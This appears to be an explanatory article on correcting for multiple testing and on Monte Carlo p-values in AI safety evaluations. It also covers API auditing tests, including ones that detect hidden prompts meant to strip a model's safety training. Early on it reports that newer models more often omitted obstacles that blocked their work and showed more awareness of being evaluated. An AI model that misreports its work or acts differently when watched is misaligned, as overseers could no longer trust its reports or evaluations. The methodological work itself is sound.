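# Multiple testing with p-values estimated by sampling in AI safety evaluation

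## Testing many safety claims at once

Multiple testing is the branch of statistics that deals with testing many hypotheses at the same time. A comparison between two AI models can mislead by chance, and among a hundred comparisons a few almost certainly will. Well-known corrections, such as the Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures, keep this kind of error within a stated limit. Each procedure takes the p-value of every comparison as input. In AI evaluation, these p-values are often estimated from random draws, which makes it less clear what the corrections still guarantee.

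Safety evaluations of language models routinely face the multiple-testing problem. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and compared them with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on a range of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as the old one on most of these tests. They did worse on two, where they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

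There is no particular reason to think that the two worse results were accidents, and chance is less likely because both concern the same habit. To check this, a reader would need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce on each test and how many tests OpenAI ran, because the two worst results out of thirty are weaker evidence than the same two results would be if they were the only ones examined. Statistics can help with that check, but it can't settle what the scores mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, read the similar scores as a sign of lost ground because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, a problem that correcting for multiple testing doesn't address. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation.

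### One test

A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect, which here means that the old and new models are equally likely to omit obstacles. Suppose that evaluators give both models the same 200 items (an item is one question, prompt or task) and sample one response from each model on each item. The two models behave alike on 180 items. On the other 20, only one model omits the obstacle, the new model in 15 cases and the old model in 5.

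If the null hypothesis is true and the items are independent, each of the 20 disagreements is like a fair coin flip. The probability of 15 or more heads in 20 flips is 21,700/1,048,576, or about 0.021. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one the evaluators observed if the null hypothesis is true.

The corrections rely on the fact that, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value at or below t is at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. So a team that rejects the null hypothesis whenever p ≤ α, with the level α set at 0.05, will raise a false alarm in at most 5% of the cases where nothing has changed. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but that probability would also depend on how plausible a change was beforehand.

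A large p-value is only weak evidence that two models behave alike. If the 20 disagreements had split 12 to 8, the p-value would have been 0.25 and the team would not have rejected the null hypothesis, even though the new model was the offender 50% more often than the old one. "About the same on most tests" can therefore mean that the models behave alike or that the tests were too small to detect a difference.

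### How false alarms add up

If the team runs m tests, each at level α, and every null hypothesis is true, the expected number of false alarms can be as high as mα. If the tests are also independent and each raises a false alarm with probability exactly α, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^m. At α = 0.05, this is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, give an example from language-model research outside safety. They studied programs that rewrite prompts automatically, and tested whether particular kinds of edit were associated with changes in accuracy on particular groups of tasks. Of their 60 tests, 11 had p-values below 0.05. If no edit had made any difference, about three would have fallen below 0.05 on average, so some of the 11 are probably real, but one can't tell which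 from the count alone. Two associations remained after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, both on tasks that require a sequence of steps. Redundant or irrelevant material in the prompt was associated with lower accuracy, and instructions to monitor one's own reasoning were associated with higher accuracy. Gong and Wen treat the uncorrected patterns as exploratory, which seems right.

Safety suites easily reach this size. From here on, a suite is the set of m hypothesis tests whose results a team corrects together. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, and Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 that appeared between 2018 and 2026 in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*. Nobody runs all of them on one model, but a single release involves many. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety testing document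 released with the model, has more than twenty separately headed evaluations before the chapter on dangerous capabilities, and at least one of those headings covers results from several test environments.

Breakdowns by category multiply the number of tests again. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*), grades a system overall and in each of 12 hazard categories, so anyone who compares two systems category by category is running 12 tests. Leaderboards allow even more comparisons. An older collection, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), tested 24 models on 5 benchmarks. A reader could compare 276 pairs of models on each benchmark, or 1,380 pairs in all.

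Some of these numbers overstate how much separate evidence there is. Solanke points out that a benchmark may report several metrics that come from nearly the same pipeline. For example, the NESSiE benchmark reports scores for safety, helpfulness and both together, all from the same keyword matching on the same paired cases. Tests on such metrics tend to err together, and some multiple-testing corrections tolerate that better than others.

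Published safety evaluations rarely give readers enough information to correct for multiple testing. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks, or 79%, use pass/fail proportions as the main or only metric, typically without confidence intervals. For example, the developers of AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, report a refusal rate of 89% as though it were exact. Pass/fail proportions are among the easiest quantities to test, so this omission would be easy to fix. But readers can't do the coin-flip calculation above from two headline percentages, because it requires knowing on which items the two models disagreed.

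### Two ways to count errors

Let R be the number of null hypotheses that a team rejects, and let V be the number of these rejections that are false because the null hypothesis is true. The team observes R but not V.

The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V, the number of false findings, is at least 1. Under this measure, a list of forty findings counts as a failure whether one of them is false or all forty are. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, where R is the total number of findings and the ratio is set to zero when R is zero. The ratio is 5% when two of forty findings are false and 100% when the only finding is false.

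The ratio V/R never exceeds 1, and it is zero whenever V is zero. The FDR is therefore never larger than the FWER, and any method that keeps the FWER below 5% also keeps the FDR below 5%. If every null hypothesis is true, any rejection makes the ratio 1, so the two rates are equal.

### Three corrections

For m tests at overall level α, the Bonferroni correction rejects a null hypothesis if its p-value is at most α/m. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, each of these is falsely rejected with probability at most α/m. The probability of at least one false rejection is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most m₀α/m and therefore at most α. No step assumes anything about how the tests are related, so the bound holds under any dependence between them.

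Sture Holm showed in 1979 that Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary. His procedure, known as a step-down rule, orders the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎, and compares the i-th with the critical value α/(m+1−i). It starts with the smallest p-value and rejects each hypothesis whose p-value is at or below its critical value. At the first p-value above its critical value, it stops and rejects none of the remaining hypotheses. The first critical value is Bonferroni's α/m, the second is α/(m−1), and the last is α.

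Holm's procedure controls the FWER under the same conditions as Bonferroni's, and the proof is short. If the first true null hypothesis that the procedure rejects is at position k, then all the hypotheses before it are false. There are only m − m₀ false null hypotheses, so k is at most m − m₀ + 1, and the critical value at that position is at most α/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, and by the same sum as before, the probability of that is at most α. Holm's procedure also never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easier to calculate.

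The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, controls the FDR instead. It uses the same ordering with the critical values iα/m. The procedure finds the largest i for which p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα/m, then rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even if some of those p-values exceed their own critical values. This is a step-up rule because the search starts at the largest p-value and stops at the first one that meets its critical value.

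A rough calculation explains the critical values. Suppose a team rejects every hypothesis with a p-value of at most t. Even if all m null hypotheses were true, at most mt p-values would fall in that range on average. If i p-values do, the share of false rejections is roughly mt/i at worst. To keep that share to α, t must be at most iα/m. The exact theorem guarantees an FDR of at most m₀α/m when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

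### A suite of ten tests

In this example, the suite has m = 10 and α = 0.05. Each null hypothesis is that a new model behaves no worse than its predecessor in some respect. The second column lists the p-values in order.

| Rank i | p-value | Bonferroni α/m | Holm α/(m+1−i) | Benjamini-Hochberg iα/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
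| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni rejects only the first null hypothesis, because the second p-value, 0.0053, is slightly above the critical value of 0.005. Holm rejects the first two, because its critical value rises to 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, after the first rejection. It stops at the third, whose p-value of 0.008 exceeds the critical value of 0.00625.

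The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts at the bottom of the table and works up. The p-values 0.80, 0.51, 0.27 and 0.09 all exceed their critical values. At rank 6, the p-value of 0.028 is below the critical value of 0.030, so the procedure rejects the hypotheses at ranks 1 through 6. It would have rejected the same six even if the fifth p-value had been 0.026, above its own critical value of 0.025.

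Without any correction the team would also have rejected six. Benjamini-Hochberg can be stricter, as when Gong and Wen's count fell from 11 to 2. Its critical value for a given p-value depends on how many others are small. In the ten-test suite, six of the ten p-values are below 0.03, far more than chance would normally produce, and all six remain significant after the correction. With 60 tests, the third-smallest p-value would have needed to be 0.0025 or less to remain significant on its own rank, and the eleventh 0.0092 or less.

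### Which error rate a safety team needs

The answer depends first on what a rejection means. In the ten-test suite, a rejection flags a possible regression, so a false rejection leads someone to look for a regression that isn't there. A team can also reverse the test by making the null hypothesis that a model's failure rate in some hazard category is above the permitted limit. A rejection then clears the model, so a false rejection clears a model that should have failed.

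FWER control suits the second kind. If a developer publishes a list of the hazard categories in which a model has met its limit, people will rely on each entry separately, so the developer wants a small probability that any entry is wrong, which Holm's procedure provides. No correction is necessary if the developer will either announce that the model meets the limit in all 12 categories or clear it in none. That announcement is false only if at least one null hypothesis is true, and the developer can make it only by rejecting that true null hypothesis too, which happens with probability at most α.

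FDR control suits screening. Suppose a team runs 200 behavioural tests on every new version of a model to decide what its staff should investigate. A false alarm wastes some hours of work, while a missed regression may reach users. Bonferroni would set the threshold at 0.00025. In the coin-flip example, the new model would then have to be the offender in 18 of the 20 disagreements to be flagged, compared with 15 for a single test at 0.05. Such a strict threshold is a poor choice when misses do more harm than false alarms. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the team accepts that, on average, a small share of the results it flags will be false alarms.

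The FDR is an average over the whole list of rejections, and it doesn't carry over to an item that someone picks out of the list. If a suite yields forty rejections at an FDR of 5% and a newspaper reports only the one about biological weapons, the 5% does not apply to that one. Whether a test is rejected also depends on the other tests in the suite. Benjamini-Hochberg at α = 0.05 does not reject a test with p = 0.04 if the nine others have p-values above 0.5, because the test is at rank 1, where the critical value is 0.005. If the nine others have p-values near zero, the same test is at rank 10, where the critical value is 0.05, and the procedure rejects it. Anyone who chooses the suite after seeing the results can exploit this, so the team should fix the list of tests in advance.

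All of these calculations treated the p-values as known. That was reasonable for the coin flips, because there is a formula for the probability. Gong and Wen had no such formula, so they based their p-values on standard errors from 500 random resamples of their data. Another 500 resamples would have given slightly different p-values. In the ten-test suite, a small difference can change how many null hypotheses are rejected. If the second p-value were 0.0056 instead of 0.0053, Holm's method would reject one instead of two.

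## What sampling estimates in an AI evaluation

When no formula gives a p-value, an evaluator can estimate it by simulation. The evaluator computes a test statistic, such as the difference between two models' failure rates, from the data and then simulates many values of that statistic, called null draws, under the null hypothesis. The share of null draws at least as extreme as the observed statistic estimates the p-value.

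The exact p-value, written p*, is the value that this share would approach if the draws continued forever while the data stayed the same. If L of B null draws are at least as extreme as the observed statistic, the sampled p-value is

p̂ = (1 + L)/(1 + B).

Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, use this formula and the term "limiting permutation p-value" for the value it approaches as B grows. The added 1s count the observed statistic as one more draw, which keeps p̂ above zero and makes it a valid p-value for any B.

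If the draws are independent given the data, L has a binomial distribution with B trials and success probability p*. The mean of p̂ is then p* + (1 − p*)/(1 + B), slightly above p*, and its standard deviation is close to √(p*(1 − p*)/B). The evaluator needs about four times as many draws to halve the standard deviation.

Some published tests of language models use the plain proportion L/B instead, which can lead to unwarranted rejections in a large suite. Suppose p* is 0.001 and the evaluator makes 1,000 draws. There is a 37% chance that no draw is as extreme as the observed statistic. L/B is then zero, so the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis under every correction, however many tests are in the suite. With 200 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00025, a quarter of the exact p-value, so the evaluator should not reject. The formula with the added 1s gives 1/1,001, which is also above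 the threshold.

### Four sources of randomness

The null draws are the only randomness the evaluator adds after the data are collected. The data already contain randomness from three sources. The items are a selection from a larger set of possible questions. The model under test usually samples its responses, so each output (one response to one item) could have been different. A grader, often another language model, then gives each output a verdict such as harmful or harmless, and it might give a different verdict if it graded the same output again.

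*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation between outputs to the same item, from data noise, which comes from the limited choice of items. An evaluator can measure prediction noise directly by sampling again on the same items, but this doesn't measure data noise because the items stay the same.

The sources of variance can differ a lot in size. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates the variance of scores that language-model graders gave to five models. For Qwen, the variance was 1.53 between items, 0.27 between outputs for the same item and 0.95 between graders, with 1.49 left over. For Claude, the estimate for outputs was zero. An evaluator who runs each combination of model, item and grader only once can't fully separate these sources, because the noise between runs can't be calculated from a single run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) therefore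 uses three runs per combination.

The design of the test determines which of these sources a p-value accounts for. Evaluators mostly use three designs, and p* means something different in each.

### Stored verdicts with permuted labels

In the earlier coin-flip example, the two models disagreed on 20 of the 200 items, and the disagreements split 15 to 5. Suppose the team has stored both models' verdicts on all 200 items. If the models behave alike, the model names on an item's two verdicts are interchangeable. To make a null draw, the team flips a coin for each item, swaps the names if it lands heads, and recounts how often the "new" model was the only offender.

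Swaps on the 180 items where the verdicts agree change nothing, so the exact p-value is the share of relabellings of the other 20 items in which the new model is the only offender on at least 15. This is the same as the coin-flip calculation, so p* is 0.0207. A sampled p-value would usually fall between 0.013 and 0.031 with 999 relabellings, and between 0.0198 and 0.0216 with 99,999.

Sampling is unnecessary in this case because the formula is easy. It becomes useful with a more complicated statistic, such as the largest gap between the models' average scores on any of a dozen overlapping topics. That statistic has no simple formula, and 200 items allow about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ relabellings, too many to list. But p* is still a definite number, the share of all those relabellings that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. The draws take little compute because a computer can shuffle stored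 verdicts without querying any model.

The same design can test whether a model has changed over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that companies serve through an API, an interface that lets other software query the model. The method repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and records the log probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). These log probabilities vary even between identical requests, partly because a server processes several users' requests together. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the mean log probabilities in two periods, and shuffling the stored responses between the periods gives the null draws. In experiments with deliberately modified models, the statistic could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

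Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. For this part they used fixed thresholds rather than p-values, flagging a change when the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Such a strict rule is sensible when nobody can confirm which changes are real, but it means no stated FWER or FDR applies to the 37.

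One null hypothesis for detecting a change in a model is that its outputs have the same distribution in two periods, so a change of hardware can lead to a rejection. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the null hypothesis that the model's parameters are the same. A rejection needs careful interpretation, because altered outputs don't always mean an altered model.

### Null draws from a reference model

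An auditor may want to know whether an API serves the advertised model. This matters for safety because an evaluation of the original model may not apply to a compressed version or to one with a hidden prompt that weakens its safeguards. If the auditor has a trusted reference copy, the null hypothesis is that the API and the copy produce outputs with the same distribution.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether an API's outputs have the same distribution as a reference model's by comparing a sample of text from each. Its main statistic is based on how often two outputs have the same token or character in the same position. The statistic is large when outputs match less across the two samples than within each sample. A null draw is the same statistic computed on two samples from the reference model. The exact p-value is the probability that a null draw is at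 least as large as the observed statistic.

This p* is as definite as the one for permuted labels, but the draws take much more computation. In the main experiments by Gao and colleagues, each of the two samples contained an average of 10 outputs for each of 25 prompts, so one null draw required 500 outputs. Generating fresh outputs for 1,000 draws would have required 500,000. To reduce the computation, they generated 15,000 outputs per prompt from the full-precision model in advance and sampled from that pool with replacement. The estimate therefore converges to the p-value implied by the pool rather than by the model itself, though the difference is probably small with a pool of that size.

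Sampling takes even more work when the statistic depends on a grader. Suppose a safety team counts harmful verdicts on 500 items and wants 999 null draws from a reference model. Without a stored pool, it must generate and grade 499,500 outputs to estimate one p-value.

Gao and colleagues also describe an alternative that shuffles the already collected outputs between the API and the reference model. It requires no new queries but may be less likely to detect a real difference. The two methods generally have different exact p-values, even though they use the same data and statistic. So p* depends on how the evaluator generates the null draws, and a report should state the method along with the number of draws.

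In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar in API fees. They corrected for using three sets of prompts but not for testing 31 endpoints. At their significance level of 0.01, however, we would expect fewer than one false alarm, so chance can't explain most of the 11.

An auditor may want to limit the number of API outputs because they may cost more than reference outputs, or because repeated prompts could attract attention. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 prompts to the API once and to a local reference copy 100 times. For each prompt, they rank the API's output among the 100 reference outputs by how predictable its words are to the reference model. If the null hypothesis is true, the ranks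 should be spread evenly, and a standard test measures how far they depart from that. Because the 100 API outputs stay the same, more reference outputs bring the p-value closer to a fixed number, apart from random tie-breaking.

The test by Zhu and colleagues was good at detecting hidden prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. It could not reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, which store the model's parameters at lower precision, and neither could the two methods they compared it with. More reference outputs make the p-value more accurate, but the test can still miss the difference.

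Some comparisons with a reference model need no null draws. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) audits relays, which resell access to other companies' models. In each audit, the model is asked to choose from a short list, such as letters or colours, 50 times for each of five prompts. A chi-squared test compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the genuine model, and a formula combines the five p-values into one. The p-value is approximate, but its error comes from the formula, not from random draws. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

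### A harm rate against a fixed limit

A developer may need to show that a model's rate of harmful outputs is below some limit, say 1%. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is 1% or higher. If the developer collects n independent outputs and k of them are harmful, the p-value is the probability of getting k or fewer harmful outputs in n when the true rate is exactly 1%. With 1 harmful output in 500, the p-value is 0.040.

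The binomial formula gives that number exactly, so null draws are unnecessary. If the developer samples more outputs from the model, the result is a larger dataset with its own p-value. The p-value for all 1,000 outputs is 0.003 if the next 500 include 1 harmful one, and 0.13 if they include 5. It's easy to confuse this with improving the estimate of the original p-value, but 0.040 was already correct for the first 500 outputs.

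If the true harm rate is below the limit, the null hypothesis is false and the p-value tends to 0 as outputs accumulate. For example, 5 harmful outputs in 1,000 give a p-value of 0.066, and the same rate in 2,000 outputs gives 0.011. If the true rate is above the limit, the p-value tends to 1.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the p-value never settles as the number of outputs, n, grows. The observed rate approaches 1%, but the p-value depends on the remaining gap divided by its standard error, √(0.01 × 0.99/n), and both shrink at about the same speed. For large n, their ratio has roughly a standard normal distribution, so the p-value is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that it is below 0.05 is about 5% at both 10,000 and a million outputs. If sampling continues without limit, the p-value will eventually fall below any positive level, so a test repeated as outputs arrive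 needs other methods.

In the first two designs, the estimated p-value approaches a fixed p* as the number of null draws grows. With a harm rate, there is no such fixed p*. Each dataset has an exact p-value, and as the dataset grows, these p-values approach 0 or 1, if anything. Which one they approach shows the developer whether the true rate is above or below the limit, but does not measure the strength of the evidence in any particular dataset.

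The relay audits by Miao and colleagues illustrate how p-values behave across new datasets. For each pair of advertised and actual models, they repeated the audit 1,000 times with fresh outputs. When the relay served the advertised model, the average p-value was between about 0.5 and 0.6, close to the average of 0.5 for evenly spread p-values. When it served a different model, the average was mostly between 0.001 and 0.0001, the lowest value their procedure allows.

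More answers made substitutions easier to detect. With GLM-5.3 as the advertised model, the share of correct decisions rose from about 0.915 with 10 answers per prompt to more than 0.995 with 50. This share is an average over 16 models, one of which is the genuine GLM-5.3. At a significance level of 0.05, the test should wrongly reject the genuine model about 5% of the time, so the share should level off near 0.997 however many answers the auditor collects.

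### What changes when a team reruns one step

Suppose a team has stored the verdicts from an evaluation and computed p̂ by permuting the labels. If it repeats only the permutations, the data and therefore p* stay the same, so any change in p̂ comes from the null draws.

Such a change can still affect the conclusions. In the earlier suite of ten tests, Holm's second rejection depended on a p-value of 0.0053. If that is the exact p-value and the team estimates it from 9,999 draws, then in about four reruns out of ten the estimate will exceed the critical value and Holm's procedure will no longer reject that hypothesis, even if the other nine p-values are exact.

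*A Framework for Monte Carlo based Multiple Testing* (Gandy and Hahn, 2014) gives a much larger example from genetics. Another group had tested 3,466 hypotheses with a sampling method and reported 2,747 significant results. Gandy and Hahn applied the same method to the same data many times. For about 353 of the hypotheses, the decision switched in more than 1% of the runs.

Next, the team keeps the outputs but runs the grader again. If any relevant verdict changes, the data change, and p* may change too. In the coin-flip example, suppose the grader no longer flags one of the 15 omissions it had found only in the new model. That leaves 19 disagreements, split 14 to 5, and p* rises from 0.021 to 0.032. If it no longer flags three of them, p* is 0.072. Three changed verdicts out of 400 are enough to move the result across the 0.05 threshold, and running more permutations would not reveal this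 problem.

How often regrading an output changes its score depends on the grader. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in one set of scores was noise within questions when the same grader scored repeatedly. For *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o mini graded the same 200 answers per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the full range of model scores, but similar to the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. In a pilot in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), 20 responses received identical scores both times. A team can check its own grader cheaply by grading a sample of outputs twice, although a consistent grader can still be wrong.

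Finally, the team queries the model again on the same items. The new outputs need new verdicts, so p* will usually change. With a hosted model, the team may not even be querying the same system. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 responses under six OpenAI model names over two months. Each response came with an identifier for the configuration that produced it, and they found between 37 and 223 different identifiers per name, even for names that refer to a dated version. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the identifier means, so these differences don't prove that the models behaved differently, but they are a reason to store outputs rather than rely on reproducing them.

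In the reference-model design, queries to the reference model serve two purposes. In the test by Gao and colleagues, one sample from the reference model is part of the observed data, and replacing it changes p*. Further samples serve as null draws, and replacing them does not change p*.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, removes most of the randomness in outputs. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) used it with one trial per question. The paper compared a model's behaviour under a plain prompt with its behaviour when told to reason step by step and when told to answer directly. A positive score means the plain prompt produced behaviour closer to step-by-step reasoning than to direct answering. On 50 school mathematics problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had an average score of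 1.87, with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

Singh and colleagues point out that the unit of variation in such a test is the question. The tiny p-value is evidence that the average score would also be positive on other questions of the same kind. It doesn't show how much the score would vary if the model sampled its answers. Measuring that would take several trials per question. Even a successful replication can have a very different p-value. When Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and lower numerical precision, the average score was almost the same, at 1.80, but the p-value was about 90 times smaller.

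The phrase "the same rejections as the exact p-values" therefore has a precise meaning only when the items, outputs and verdicts are fixed. Each of the m tests then has a fixed p*, and a correction such as Holm's rejects a fixed set of hypotheses when applied to those values. We can then ask how likely the sampled p-values are to give the same set, and how many null draws would make this likely enough. The guarantees that Gandy and Hahn prove are of this kind, conditional on the data. If another team runs the model again and gets different rejections, each team's rejections may still match those from its own exact p-values.

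## Error control and agreement with the exact p-values

A team that applies a multiple-testing correction to sampled p-values can aim for error control, agreement with the exact p-values, or both. Error control limits how often the team makes false rejections over many studies, each with new data and new null draws. Agreement means that, in the current study, the correction rejects the same hypotheses as it would with the exact p-values. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, treat both as sensible aims and show that neither implies the other.

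A procedure can easily control error without agreeing with the exact p-values. For example, a team that ignores its data and rejects a null hypothesis whenever a twenty-sided die lands on 1 will reject true null hypotheses at the intended rate of 5%, but its decisions will be unrelated to p*.

For the opposite case, suppose a team rejects whenever p* is at most 0.05, and also rejects 1% of the time when p* is higher. Whatever the data, its decision matches the exact one at least 99% of the time. But it can reject a true null hypothesis 5.95% of the time, more than the 5% it promised.

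A false rejection can occur only if the exact p-value also leads to a rejection or the two decisions differ. If the first event has probability at most α and the second at most ε, the error rate is at most α + ε. The same bound holds for the FWER of a whole suite if the exact p-values keep it at or below α and the complete list of rejections matches the exact one except with probability ε. It also holds for the FDR under the same conditions, because the share of false rejections never exceeds 1. A team can keep the error rate at or below α by testing at level α − ε, but then its rejections agree with the exact ones at that stricter level.

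This bound assumes that the exact p-values are valid. If the null draws do not follow the null hypothesis, extra draws only bring the estimate closer to an incorrect p-value.

### Why the sampled p-value is valid at any B

Let T₀ be the observed statistic and T₁, …, T_B the null draws. The proof requires only that these 1 + B values are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution.

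L counts the null draws at least as large as T₀, so 1 + L is the rank of T₀ from the top. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to 1 + B equally likely. The sampled p-value p̂ = (1 + L)/(1 + B) is at most t exactly when the rank is at most t(1 + B), so

P(p̂ ≤ t) = ⌊t(1 + B)⌋/(1 + B) ≤ t,

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. Ties do no harm. If we break them at random, the rank of T₀ can only move up the list, so p̂ is at least as large as the p-value without ties would be.

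Error control does not require B, the number of draws, to be large. With 19 draws, a team testing at 0.05 rejects only if the observed statistic exceeds all 19, which has probability 1/20 under the null hypothesis. A small B does reduce power, the ability to detect real effects.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) derives the same result differently. For a continuous statistic and a true null hypothesis, p* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over possible datasets. Given p*, L is binomial. Averaging over p* gives each value of L from 0 to B the same probability, 1/(1 + B). The derivation shows that validity holds on average over datasets.

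Whether exchangeability holds depends on the design. When a team permutes stored verdicts, the actual labelling is as likely under the null hypothesis as any relabelling, so the observed statistic behaves like one more draw. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions and proofs for this case. When the null draws are fresh samples from a reference model, they have the same distribution as the observed statistic if the API serves that model. Exchangeability is only approximate if the team reuses a finite pool of reference outputs.

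Random permutations can also repeat the observed arrangement, which makes the formula slightly too cautious. Phipson and Smyth give an example with two groups of five observations and 100 random permutations. If none gives a result as extreme as the observed one, the formula gives a p-value of 0.0099, though 0.0080 would be valid. The difference shrinks toward zero as the number of possible arrangements grows.

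Holm's procedure controls the FWER at any B because its proof requires only that a true null hypothesis has a p-value at or below t with probability at most t, and sampled p-values have that property. The p-values may depend on one another in any way, including through shared null draws.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also depends on how the p-values are related. The usual condition is either independence or PRDS, a form of positive dependence in which a larger p-value for a true null hypothesis never makes large p-values elsewhere less likely. Fischer and colleagues show that sampling preserves independence and a slightly strengthened version of PRDS if the evaluator makes separate null draws for each test. If the exact p-values meet neither condition, the standard proof of FDR control doesn't apply, however many draws the evaluator makes.

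### Why the plain proportion fails

For a single test, using L/B instead raises the false positive rate only slightly. By the rank argument, a true null hypothesis gives L/B ≤ α with probability (⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), which is 5.09% for α = 0.05 and 1,000 draws.

When the null hypothesis is true, the probability that L/B is at most α never falls below 1/(B + 1), however small α is. With 999 draws, L/B is zero with probability 0.001, which is four times the Bonferroni threshold for 200 tests at the 0.05 level.

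If all 200 null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one estimated p-value is zero is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Every correction rejects a hypothesis whose estimated p-value is zero, so a team that believes it has held the FWER to 5% has an actual rate of at least 18%. With 99 draws, this probability rises to 87%.

Phipson and Smyth wrote their paper because they kept finding this mistake in genetics, including in public software that can return p-values of exactly zero. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations per gene, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect.

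In a large suite, the rejections depend on the smallest p-values, where a tiny absolute error can be a huge relative one. The plain proportion is an unbiased estimate of p*, but it doesn't allow for this uncertainty. The added 1s introduce just enough upward bias to do so, and they require no extra computation.

### Resampling risk

Error control does not guarantee that a team would get the same list of rejections from another set of null draws. The relevant quantity is the resampling risk, the probability that a decision based on the sampled p-value differs from the decision based on p* when the data are fixed and only the null draws vary.

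Stoepker and Castro give an example in which the exact p-value, p*, is 0.06 and the sampled p-value uses 1,000 draws. The exact p-value is too large to reject at 0.05, but the sampled one leads to a rejection in about 7.8% of runs. They compare this with the planned error rate of 5% and consider such an excess unacceptable in many settings. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 5% is an average over all datasets and the 7.8% is the rejection rate for a single dataset.

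With 999 draws and a continuous statistic, the rate of false rejections is exactly 5%, the same as with exact p-values. In just under 0.3% of studies of a true null hypothesis, the draws produce a rejection that p* would not, and in an equal share they prevent one that p* would produce. These disagreements cancel in the error rate, but people who rely on a particular study can still get a different result from the one p* would give.

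Gandy (2009) points out in *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* that, for any fixed number of draws B, the worst-case resampling risk across datasets is at least 50%. Let q be the probability of a rejection when p* is exactly α. Rejection is the correct decision there, so the risk is 1 − q. If p* is slightly above α, the probability of a rejection is almost the same, but rejection is now the wrong decision, so the risk is about q. At least one of q and 1 − q is 50% or more.

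In the suite of ten tests from earlier, two decisions have exact p-values close to their critical values. One is Holm's second rejection, with an exact p-value of 0.0053 against a critical value of 0.00556. With 999 draws, every sampled p-value is a multiple of 0.001, so this one must be 0.005 or lower for Holm to reject. That allows at most 4 of the 999 null draws to be as extreme as the observed statistic, but the expected number is 5.3. If the other nine p-values are exact, the rejection occurs in only about 39% of runs, so the resampling risk is about 61%.

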